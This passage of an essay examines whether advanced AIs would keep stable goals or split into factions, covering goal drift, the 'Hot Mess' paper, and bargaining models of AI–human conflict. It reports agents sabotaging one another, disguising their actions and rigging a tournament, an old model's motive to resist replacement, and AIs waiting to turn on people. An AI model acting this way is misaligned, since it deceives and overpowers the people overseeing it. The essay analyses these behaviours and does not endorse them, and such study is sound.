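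Tivy's argument is stronger against a singleton that is supposed to last forever, because small risks add up. If an agent rewrites itself a million times, and each revision has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that at least one revision corrupts them is about 63%. The agent could reduce the risk by having older versions approve each change, or it could stop rewriting itself.

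### Reasons for an agent to protect its goals

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave the standard argument for stable goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An agent judges every plan by its current goals, including plans to change those goals. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The agent will try to prevent the change because its altered self would destroy books, which is a terrible outcome by its current goals. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that other agents would treat better if its goals were different.

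Omohundro's argument explains why an agent would want to keep its goals, but doesn't show that it would be able to. Many people who valued honesty have become corrupt through steps too small to notice. Tivy could accept everything Omohundro says about motive and still hold that the agent will fail to keep its goals. The argument also assumes the agent already has settled goals about the future, so it can't show that an AI will come to have them.

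Coherence arguments are meant to show that capable AIs will come to look like agents with one set of goals. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. After three swaps it has the drink it started with and three fewer pennies. According to these arguments, an agent that never loses money in this way must act as if it were maximising a single utility function, a consistent numerical score for outcomes. Competition and training both select against waste, so capable AIs should come to behave like this.

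One of two well-known objections comes from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who pointed out in 2018 that one can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that gives the highest score to exactly those twitches. So coherence in this formal sense doesn't imply that an agent pursues anything we would recognise as a goal.

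The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed a different part of the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). An agent may have no preference between two very different things, such as a house by the sea and a flat in the city. It might then swap the house for the flat, and later swap the flat for the same house with a leaking roof, which leaves it worse off. But it can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down, and it doesn't need a single score that ranks the house against the flat to do so.

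Both objections refute the claim that coherence is a mathematical necessity. The practical reason to expect coherence remains, because an agent that constantly undid its own work would be of little use and its developers would try to fix it.

### Minds as coalitions

We would expect a committee to have a gap in its preferences like the one Thornley describes. If one member cares about the sea and another about the city, and every swap needs the consent of both, the committee will refuse many swaps in either direction. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, proposed in 2019 that we should often understand agents as such committees. In 2023 he and David Lorell argued that these committees have a reason to become more unified. If one swap would help the first member a lot and hurt the second a little, and another would do the reverse, both members gain by agreeing in advance to accept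 both swaps. A committee that makes enough of these agreements behaves more and more like an agent with one set of goals.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, develops the idea further in what he calls coalitional agency, notably in *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025). On his account, capable minds consist of parts with their own beliefs and goals, which reach joint decisions through something like bargaining, and the same description should fit a person, a company or an AI. If a mind just added up what its parts want, each part could gain by exaggerating, as a department does when it asks for twice the budget it needs. Ngo therefore looks for decision procedures that give the parts a reason to be honest.

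If he is right, Tivy is correct that division never disappears, but the mind need not break up. A coalition with good rules can hold together for a long time and act decisively, and its members can benefit from maintaining it even without a common enemy. It is harder to say whether they would keep to the rules once one part became much stronger than the others. The theory is still a sketch and makes few predictions about current AI systems.

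### Measuring inconsistency in AI errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a research programme run by Anthropic, tried to measure how consistent AI systems are when they fail. A model might fail because it reliably pursues the wrong outcome, or because it is a "hot mess" that does something different every time. To separate the two, they gave models the same task many times and used a standard statistical formula:

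error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 when the mistakes have no pattern.

Take a piece of code that either passes a test (scored 1) or fails it (scored 0). The error is the average squared distance of the scores from 1. For three models that each make ten attempts, the formula gives:

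| Passes in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes from the Chinese company Alibaba. All are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science (the GPQA benchmark) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about the model's own attitudes, for example to being shut down. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

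Their most robust finding is that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer or take more actions. Models usually reason for longer when a question is hard, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were much less consistent. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample when asked about being disconnected.

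In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every difficulty level. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size. Hägele and colleagues describe this last trend as noisy. The Gemma3 and Llama3 families showed much the same pattern on MMLU, except that error-incoherence did not rise for Llama3 on the hardest questions.

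They also trained small models to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the models improved faster at aiming for the lowest point than at reaching it reliably.

Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency, as the voting methods for long tasks would suggest. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again. Giving models a larger reasoning budget helped slightly, except with Sonnet 4.

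Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They made an important exception for cases where developers train a model towards the wrong goal. As models improve, their behaviour should vary less and match the training goal more closely, so any fault in that goal would eventually account for most of the remaining errors.

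### The survey behind the idea

The paper grew out of an informal survey by co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who recruited 14 scientists. Four of them listed 60 entities, which included AI models, living things, famous people and organisations. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described as how well one can explain an entity's behaviour as the pursuit of a single fixed goal. Nobody did both rankings, and the participants did not know the hypothesis. In every category, the entities that one group judged more intelligent were the ones the other group judged less coherent.

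Eleven rankings are not much evidence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been ranking the same thing. Readers of his post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suggested that people call a thing coherent when it is simple to describe. An oak tree seems coherent, but if it needs water, it won't press a lever to get some. The choice of organisations is also a problem, because people tend to think of famous ones. An organisation can become famous by being clever or by being well run, so the two qualities will seem negatively correlated among famous organisations even if they are unrelated in general.

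One reader rewrote the argument from the point of view of an amoeba, which concludes that humans are too muddled to be a threat. Humans kill amoebas all the time, on purpose and by accident, and the amoebas' greater consistency doesn't protect them. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this objection by suggesting that an entity's effective power is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. If capability grows tenfold while the coherent share halves, effective power still grows fivefold.

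### What the critics of the paper say

The main critique of the 2026 paper is RobertM's post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He objected that the ratio doesn't measure how much error there is. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million scores as almost completely incoherent, though it is almost never wrong, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent.

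As the table above shows, error-incoherence on a single pass-or-fail test always equals the pass rate. A small model that always fails has an error-incoherence of 0%, and a larger one that succeeds six times in ten has 60%, so the larger model is rated more incoherent only because it has begun to solve the problem. This may explain some of the rise with model size on hard questions. It doesn't explain the finding about reasoning length, because models are less accurate on questions that need long reasoning, and lower accuracy would reduce error-incoherence on any one test.

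RobertM also argued that inability is different from inclination. The smallest models in the synthetic experiment had high bias because they couldn't follow the path, and nobody would say they were pursuing a goal of their own. He thought the results on size were mixed at best and tended to contradict the paper's emphasis. A co-author conceded in reply that the word "coherence" had confused readers, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence.

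Sohl-Dickstein defended the central claim, replying that companies train their models to make fewer errors but do not really train for whether the remaining errors are consistent, so it is worth measuring how consistent they are. He would much prefer a model whose rare failures are inconsistent, because its bad behaviour would be less likely to add up across instances and over time. This is a fair answer if a model's harmful actions are failures of the kind the paper measured. It is less reassuring if a model competently pursues a harmful goal, because the inconsistent errors would then be errors in carrying out the harm.

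*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that attempts with longer reasoning scatter more. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, but a long argument can be found for almost any answer. The greater scatter would then come from the questions, whatever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

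The measure may also combine different problems. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, an agent can do harm because it loses track of something it read earlier, never looks for information it needs, or has the wrong values. The post predicts that lost information explains most of the inconsistency in long tasks. It proposes testing this by repeating the crucial information just before the agent decides. If the failure then disappears, the agent had the right goal but lost track of it. This experiment is easy to run, and its result would be better evidence about the stability of goals than the ratio is.

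Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "coherent". In the discussion of RobertM's post, one commenter agreed that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, in that its parts fit together less well. Yet it can now coordinate far more work towards a result. A takeover requires this second kind of coherence, but the survey mostly concerned how well the parts fit together.

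### Tests on newer models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and they note in their summary that the models were frontier systems only at that time. Researchers studying newer models have measured other kinds of consistency, with varied results.

One kind is consistency of preference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that as models grow larger, their choices between pairs of outcomes look more like those of an agent with a single utility function. Circular preferences, like the one for tea, coffee and juice, fell below 1% in the largest models. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) applied a harder test, writing seven versions of each of 100 statements from that study, from least to most desirable. A consistent model should choose a more desirable version over a fixed alternative at least as often as it chooses a less desirable one.

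OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept the whole order in only 41% of these comparisons without reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74% respectively. So coherence did not simply increase with size, though reasoning helped models of every size. The test is strict in that a single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, but lenient in that a model passes if it rejects all seven every time. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how incoherent the models are overall, but they show that having few circular preferences on a fixed list does not establish that a model has a stable set of values.

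*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether models' probability judgments fit together. If there is a 50% chance of rain, and a match has a 60% chance of cancellation in the rain and a 10% chance otherwise, the overall chance of cancellation must be 35%. Two of the seven models stayed within about 2 percentage points of such totals on average. Others were inconsistent in ways that persisted when the researchers reworded the questions. Hägele and colleagues' method would treat such a persistent mistake as bias, and so as a sign of coherence, although most people would call the model incoherent.

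The tests most relevant to Tivy's argument follow an agent over time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent it tested tended to drift from its assigned goal over long tasks and under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with orders to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to favour companies with low emissions. Over 30 rounds, the only model that drifted more than slightly was GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model.

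But the newer models did much worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had already drifted. Several continued in the same direction, though their instructions still told them to maximise profit. Some identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to pursuing profit. In a further test, the experimenters changed the instructions partway through, from profit to low emissions. Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning held on to its old goal too firmly and kept pursuing profit.

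These agents received their goals as written instructions, so the results may not apply to goals that a model acquires in training. The results do suggest that drift in current systems works differently from the process Tivy describes. The agents drifted because they imitated the record of earlier decisions, not because they had departments with budgets to defend or because success had made their goal obsolete. Better training or a clean record might prevent this, but imitation could also spread one agent's changed goal to every agent that later takes over its work.

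## What could divide AIs into factions

AIs that hold firmly to their goals can still clash if those goals differ. Copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but each copy also gets goals from its principal, its instructions and its experience, which can differ between copies.

### What identical copies can disagree about

The most obvious source of division is that AIs serve different principals. If a buyer and a seller each use an agent that runs on the same model, one agent will push for a low price and the other for a high one. Sharing the same weights even helps cause this conflict, because developers train models to serve whoever instructs them and every copy inherits that disposition. Agents with different principals can still cooperate, however, as when the agents of competing sellers agree to fix prices.

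A single principal can also set copies against each other by giving them conflicting instructions. A company might tell one agent to cut the cost of running its website and another to make the site faster. Having the same weights doesn't remove this conflict either, but how the model was trained may affect how it ends. If training has made the model care about what the company wants overall, either copy may stop and ask, but if it has made the model finish its assignment no matter what, both will press on.

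Even copies with exactly the same instructions can come into conflict if their goal refers to the agent that holds it. If two brothers each hope that "I will inherit the farm", they use the same words, but their hopes are incompatible. Philosophers call words like "I" and "my" indexical, because what they refer to depends on who uses them. An AI that wants to finish "my task" has an indexical goal, and so do all its copies. Identical weights make this worse, since every copy will want the computing time for itself. A model that wanted all the company's tasks finished, whichever instance did the work, would not have this conflict with its copies. Training could produce either kind of goal. Rewarding each instance for its own result favours indexical goals, while rewarding a team for its joint result favours goals that all the copies can share.

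### A fight between copies

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on conflicting instructions, based on behaviour it had seen in real use. In each episode, three instances of the same Claude model worked on the same Python program, on a computer they could all access. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, so they couldn't all succeed. None knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

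Each agent was following its orders and kept finding that its changes had disappeared. With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, though none had started out hostile. They began to protect their own work and sabotage everyone else's by shutting down one another's programs, cutting off one another's access to the shared computer and disguising their actions, sometimes as another agent's.

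Some episodes ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended when all but one agent gave up or all three agreed on a truce, and some did not end within the four hours. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or not at all. In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and meant no harm. They apologised in notes left with the code, removed the harmful programs they had planted and asked for a person to decide.

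The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some of its episodes one agent won by force before restoring the others' access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concluded that the ability to settle a conflict does not simply improve with a model's other abilities, because a more capable model can also take forceful action sooner. It suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worst because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

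In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle their disagreement with a tournament in which each would build its version of the program and the fastest would win. The agent told to use the language Rust proposed an objective test, but its private reasoning shows that it looked for measures that would seem neutral while favouring Rust, and that it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents accepted the result, although this meant abandoning their own instructions.

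Copies of one model can therefore come into sharp conflict. The three agents had the same weights and differed only in their instructions, so the cause is unusually clear. People given the same three orders might well have quarrelled too, though they would probably have suspected a mix-up sooner. The result is weaker evidence about factions, because a faction is a group and here each agent fought for itself. It also comes from one company's tests of its own models, in which the agents had to discover the conflict for themselves. The agent that rigged the tournament in its own favour and then called it fair behaved more like a human, as a department head might when allowed to choose the performance targets.

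### Experience, new versions and competition

Copies of the same AI may diverge over time. Each instance gathers a record of what it has done and what others have done to it, and two instances with the same weights but different records can behave quite differently. Identical weights still limit how far they diverge. If developers also let each instance's weights change as it works, their common origin will do much less to keep them alike.

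In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied what might happen to agents that adapt in this way. Seven agents, running on very small language models from three families, competed for a limited resource, such as charging points for electric cars. In every round, each agent either tried to get access or held back. If too many tried, the agents that had held back scored a point and the others lost one. Each agent had a setting for how far it followed or bet against its model's forecast of demand, and this setting changed with experience.

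Within about 50 rounds, the agents had typically split into two opposed groups of three, with one agent left over. They divided by disposition rather than by model family, so one of Meta's two models consistently joined the group of models from another family. But Johnson had programmed in the tendency to form groups, and leaves open whether agents would form them unprompted. The experiment therefore suggests only where AIs might divide if they did form tribes.

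Johnson also compared these groups with a population of identical models that learn. When the resource was scarce, the identical learners overloaded it most, because they could all try to use it at once. Splitting into opposed groups limited how many tried at once. Factions are therefore not always the worse outcome, and very similar agents can still interfere badly with each other.

Successive versions of a model have different weights, so identical weights can't unite an old version with its replacement. The old version may also have a reason to resist being replaced, since by Omohundro's argument it will judge its successor by its own current goals. Developers widen the difference when they train a new version to avoid behaviour they disliked in the last one. Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5 came from the same company but usually ended the same kind of dispute in opposite ways, so a team made up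 of both might disagree about how to make peace.

Competition among companies and states could divide AIs into factions without anyone planning it. Customers will keep the AIs that get results for them, and armies will keep the ones that win, so AIs that fight hard for their own side may become more common. Identical weights would remove this pressure only if a single model had no rivals. Similar designs would not be enough to prevent conflict. Fighter planes on opposing sides of the Second World War looked much alike because each air force had adopted what worked.

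### Why copies might stay united

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AIs would probably be very similar to one another. Training a model costs far more than running it, so whoever trains the first advanced AI will be able to run many copies, and most organisations will find it cheaper to rent one than to train their own. Those that train their own will imitate the method that already worked, because a failed attempt would be expensive. If the first AI helps to build the second, the second will tend to inherit its virtues and faults. By the time smaller and more reckless groups can build something similar, the leading systems will be far ahead.

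If Hubinger is right, either nearly all AIs will have goals that suit people or nearly none will, so we should not count on good AIs to protect us from bad ones. AIs that shared bad goals could all wait for the best moment to turn against people.

One critic replied that AIs could share a learning method and still acquire different goals, because companies adapt them to different jobs with different data. Hubinger answered that once a model is general enough, this further training mostly specifies which task to do and doesn't change the model's underlying goals. The critic also pointed out that humans are built very much alike and still fail to reach agreements, and that even identical systems would clash if their goals were indexical, meaning defined relative to the system that holds them. Hubinger accepted that AIs serving different people would have some such conflicts, but he expected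 these to be less dangerous than a confrontation between trustworthy and untrustworthy AIs.

Part of the forecast has not come true, since several companies have trained leading models of their own. But Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, which supports the idea that similar methods produce similar minds. The fight over the program is harder to reconcile with easy cooperation. Those agents were as similar as Hubinger's argument could require, yet many of them failed to agree on something far less important than control of the world. He could reply that their goals came from their instructions, and that AIs pursuing a goal from their training would all be pursuing the same one. That is true only if the goal concerns the world rather than being indexical. Similar minds don't guarantee good joint decisions either. Anthropic's agents played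 repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. The agents could talk to each other and all settled on the same strategy, but then they all betrayed each other at the same moment and everyone's score collapsed.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) made the boldest case for unity, though he was writing about emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, rather than other kinds of AI. He argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are each willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

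A superorganism's main advantage is that it can copy and delete its members freely. Human workers get tired, bored and distracted, but a superorganism could save a worker's state at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short job and delete it afterwards. It could also try out teaching methods on thousands of copies and build the next generation from the best pupils. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape this treatment, but a member of a superorganism would accept it. In a market where wages barely cover the rent on the computer, even a modest gain in productivity would let a superorganism drive more selfish emulations out of business.

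Shulman saw that copies would drift apart as they had different experiences. His remedy was to delete each copy before it had changed much and replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state, whose loyalty its makers could test thoroughly in advance. A government could fill its army, police and civil service this way with officials who all had the same unchanging values. Unity would also make such a state more dangerous. People who cared about their own lives would think it terrible to lose 90% of their population to retaliation, even if striking first destroyed their rival. For a superorganism, those losses would be like its routine deletions, as long as it could replace the lost copies afterwards.

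Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values have greater drawbacks than Shulman suggests. Copies that do different work adapt to it, and there may be no easy way to combine what they learn in a single mind. An organisation that keeps returning to one saved state therefore loses much of that learning, and the copy that is best on average may do each job worse than a specialist would. It is also unclear whether a mind's values can be kept separate while the rest of it adapts. Parts of a brain and members of a team share values closely, but species and nations share them much less. Hanson thinks ordinary property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of what Shulman wants from self-sacrifice. He grants that many copies of one well-trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers do, but sees no reason for this to extend to the whole world.

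Language models fit Shulman's scheme better than emulations in one respect. An emulation would inherit a human fear of death, whereas an instance of a language model has that fear only if training put it there. Companies already start a fresh instance for a task and close it afterwards, without giving it a say. But Hanson's objection about learning applies to language models too. A fresh instance doesn't know what the last one learned, which gives companies a reason to build agents with long memories, and those agents are the most likely to diverge from one another. How united copies remain may depend on whether developers can pass on a skill without the habits and loyalties that came with it.

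Even if superorganisms were perfectly united internally, several could arise from different people, each with its own interests. Shulman's argument implies larger and more disciplined sides, but getting from there to a single side would take further steps.

### Agreement in very large groups

A large group of AIs might also split without any conflict of interest, if its members can't reach a common decision. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia examined this with simulated groups in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Every agent in a group ran on the same model and began with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. Then one agent at a time saw what all the others had chosen and chose again, until each had done so about ten times. If the agents still disagreed, the experimenters separated the two camps and repeated the test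 on each.

A group of 150 agents running on Meta's Llama 3 70B split repeatedly until the subgroups were small enough to agree. One subgroup of 25 quickly became unanimous.

Nearly all the models followed the same rule. Let *m* be the lead of the first option over the second, as a share of the group, so that *m* is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone prefers the first option. The probability that an agent picks the first option is then

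*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where tanh is a smooth curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. When β is 0, agents toss a coin, and the larger it is, the more closely they follow the majority. If 30 agents out of 50 prefer the first option, *m* is 0.2, and an agent will join them 60% of the time when β is 1 but 83% of the time when β is 4. Physicists use the same formula for the way atoms line up in a magnet.

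When the majority force β is below 1, the group stays close to an even split. A somewhat higher β produces a lasting majority but not full agreement, because a few agents keep switching to the other side. In a unanimous group, each choice goes against the majority with a probability of about *e*^(−2β), so a group of *N* agents has about *N* × *e*^(−2β) dissenters at any one time. This number drops below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups thus need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force weakens as the group grows, so agreement becomes very unlikely beyond a certain size.

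De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They did not find a limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest they tried. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge tended to have higher limits. Anthropologists often say that informal human groups can hold together with up to about 200 members.

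These results give little support to the idea that AIs must split into factions as their numbers grow, since the stronger models stayed together in larger groups than people usually manage. They also don't show that AIs would agree about anything important, because the agents had no memory, nothing to gain or lose, and no right answer to find. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the experiment shows one basic ingredient of cooperation but not the ability to do complex work together. Unlike human splits, in which each side believes in its cause, these came from random lapses, and the experimenters turned them into separate groups. The models are also two years old or more, and newer ones may not have the same limits.

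De Marzo also told Öz that a strong majority force could lead agents to settle on a harmful choice, even if each agent's goals are acceptable, because they all follow one another. The better AIs are at agreeing, the fewer may hold out when the majority is wrong.

### Whether AIs take sides as people do

People favour their own group even when the groups mean nothing. Psychologists show this in minimal-group experiments by dividing people over something trivial, such as which of two painters they prefer, and then asking them to share out rewards. Language models learn from what people write, so they might have picked up the same bias.

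Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, looked for these biases in 56 models. They had each model complete two thousand sentences that began "We are" or "They are", and used a separate program to rate the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. In the pooled results, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In the human web text that developers often use for training, the differences were 68% and 69%. Most of the models did not differ statistically from the human average.

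The bias depended heavily on the models' training text. When Hu and colleagues trained some of them further on posts by American Republicans and Democrats, the second figure rose from 82% to 550%. When they removed the friendly sentences about "us" and the hostile ones about "them" from the posts before training one small model, it ended up about as biased as before this extra training, or less so. Models trained to follow instructions, as nearly all commercial ones are, were also less biased.

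Models can learn the language of human factions. But when a model completes "They are" with an insult, it is predicting what a person might write next, and "we" in its sentences usually refers to a group of people. Hu and colleagues' tests can't show whether the model would treat itself as a member of a group and act on that membership.

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested agents' behaviour using fifteen OpenAI models and three from Anthropic. Eight agents, in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, shared out points for ten rounds. Each agent then made a series of decisions about how to divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other.

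When the agents could not keep any points themselves, the group names alone led most models to give their own side several more points than the other. Earlier experiments with language models had all used this version, in which agents give up nothing by being generous. Once agents could keep points, the effect of the names fell to about two points. What the agents had seen during the ten rounds now mattered more, adding between about 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism on eleven of the OpenAI models. This favouritism extended to strangers who shared only the agent's group label.

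To find out why, Chen replaced the ten rounds with invented histories. The table shows how many more points the agents then gave to their own group than to the other:

| Model | After seeing each group favour itself | After seeing everyone share equally | After seeing their own group favour the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
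| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

An agent with a built-in loyalty to its group would not turn against it so readily. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to what they had seen their group do. GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case. When Astra agents played the ten rounds themselves, they split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions, so each agent saw only fair splits and kept splitting fairly. When they were shown a history of groups that favoured themselves, they favoured their own group too. Opus 5.5 was the exception. It copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

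Stronger models also paid attention to individuals. When a member of their own group had been mean to them and a member of the other group had been generous, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest stayed with their group. Agents whose own group turned on them usually said they wanted to leave. An apology helped win them back, but with nearly every model it helped more if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the culprits.

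Some of this looks very human, since people also copy their neighbours' prejudices and resent betrayal. Other results look less human. When groups had unequal wealth and agents could change group for free, members of the poor groups almost never moved to a richer one. An agent's loyalties also depended on the record it was shown, which an operator could delete, whereas nobody can delete a family's memory of a feud. The effects also depend on how the task is worded. Plainer prose removed the influence of history on several of the smaller models, so Chen makes the strong claim only for the nine more capable ones.

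This evidence suggests that models have learned from people how factions behave and will behave that way when their surroundings prompt it, but that most have no factional loyalty of their own. Because they conform to their surroundings, the outcome is hard to predict from the model alone. A population of fair-minded agents could stay fair indefinitely, but a few partisan agents, or a person who wanted to start a quarrel, might be enough to divide it. The investment agents that continued an earlier agent's drift showed the same tendency to continue whatever was in the record. Incompatible orders were enough to cause the fight over the program, without any learned factional behavior or conformity.

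*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models agree more readily with a majority of their own group than with a majority of another, even when the groups are only colours, such as Blue and Gold. This preference was strongest when the majority were fellow AIs. The models didn't discount a human majority, perhaps because training had taught them to take people seriously, or because they assume that anyone without a label is human. Agreeing with other AIs about the answer to a question is very different from siding with them in a conflict, but the bias would tend to unite AIs that have different principals and instructions.

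## How AIs with different goals could reach and keep agreements

AIs with conflicting goals don't have to fight. Fighting uses up resources, so if both sides can roughly predict the outcome, they would both do better to divide the resources accordingly without fighting. Anyone who expects advanced AIs to split into warring factions has to explain why such clever agents would miss a bargain that suited them both. Political scientists have long asked why states miss such bargains and go to war.

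### Why rational parties fight

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from a simple model. A and B are in dispute over something they can divide, such as territory or computing power. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. On average, then, a war is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so both do better than war if they agree on any share for A between

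*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 of the disputed value by fighting, whoever won. Both sides would then prefer any deal that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of this range equals their combined loss from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. AIs that could settle a dispute through a quick hacking contest with little damage would have less room for agreement than nuclear powers do.

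Some prizes are hard to divide, such as Fearon's example of the throne of Spain, over which France and Prussia went to war in 1870. But one side can pay the other to give way, or they can draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have for construction contracts. In the example above, a draw could give A everything with probability 0.6, and nobody would have to fight. But if A loses the draw, it still has a 60% chance of winning a war, so it will attack. Overall, A ends up with everything 84% of the time, so B would be foolish to take part unless someone could enforce the result.

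Fearon concludes that rational parties fight mainly because they have private information they are tempted to lie about or because they can't commit to keeping a bargain.

Private information can prevent a deal. If A believes it would win with probability 0.75 but B puts A's chance at 0.4, A will demand at least 0.65 and B will concede at most 0.5, so no deal is acceptable to both. This happens whenever A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of it by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Here the estimates differ by 0.35 and the combined losses are 0.2.

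Rivals who disagree about their relative strength can't easily settle it by talking. Neither has much reason to believe the other, because each gets better terms by seeming stronger than it is. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its chances, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win.

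Two sides can also agree on all the facts and still fight because neither can trust the other. Fearon imagines two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does, and each side loses 0.1 of the value of the stakes by fighting. A needs a share of at least 0.65 to prefer peace to a surprise attack, but B will concede at most 0.55, so no split satisfies both. People usually deter cheating by refusing to deal with the cheat again, but a victim that has been destroyed can't do this. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages rarely ruled out every bargain between states and more often just narrowed the range. These advantages could be larger between AIs that can disable one another's computers without warning.

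Powell (2006) traces this and other failures of commitment to large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year and will be 0.9 next year. If B fights now, it can expect 0.3. If it waits, A will be able to demand at least 0.8, leaving B with 0.2 or less from then on. A can promise not to use its new strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise. A could compensate B by offering it more this year, but that won't be enough if the later years matter much more.

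The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this model to a conflict between AIs and people and thinks both problems would be unusually severe. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of military victory from its score on a multiple-choice test, and there have been no earlier wars between AIs and people to learn from. AIs also keep improving, sometimes in sudden jumps, which are harder to bargain over than gradual change. And some of what the two sides would most want to negotiate would change the balance of power, since AIs would become stronger if allowed to improve themselves and weaker if they accepted an off switch.

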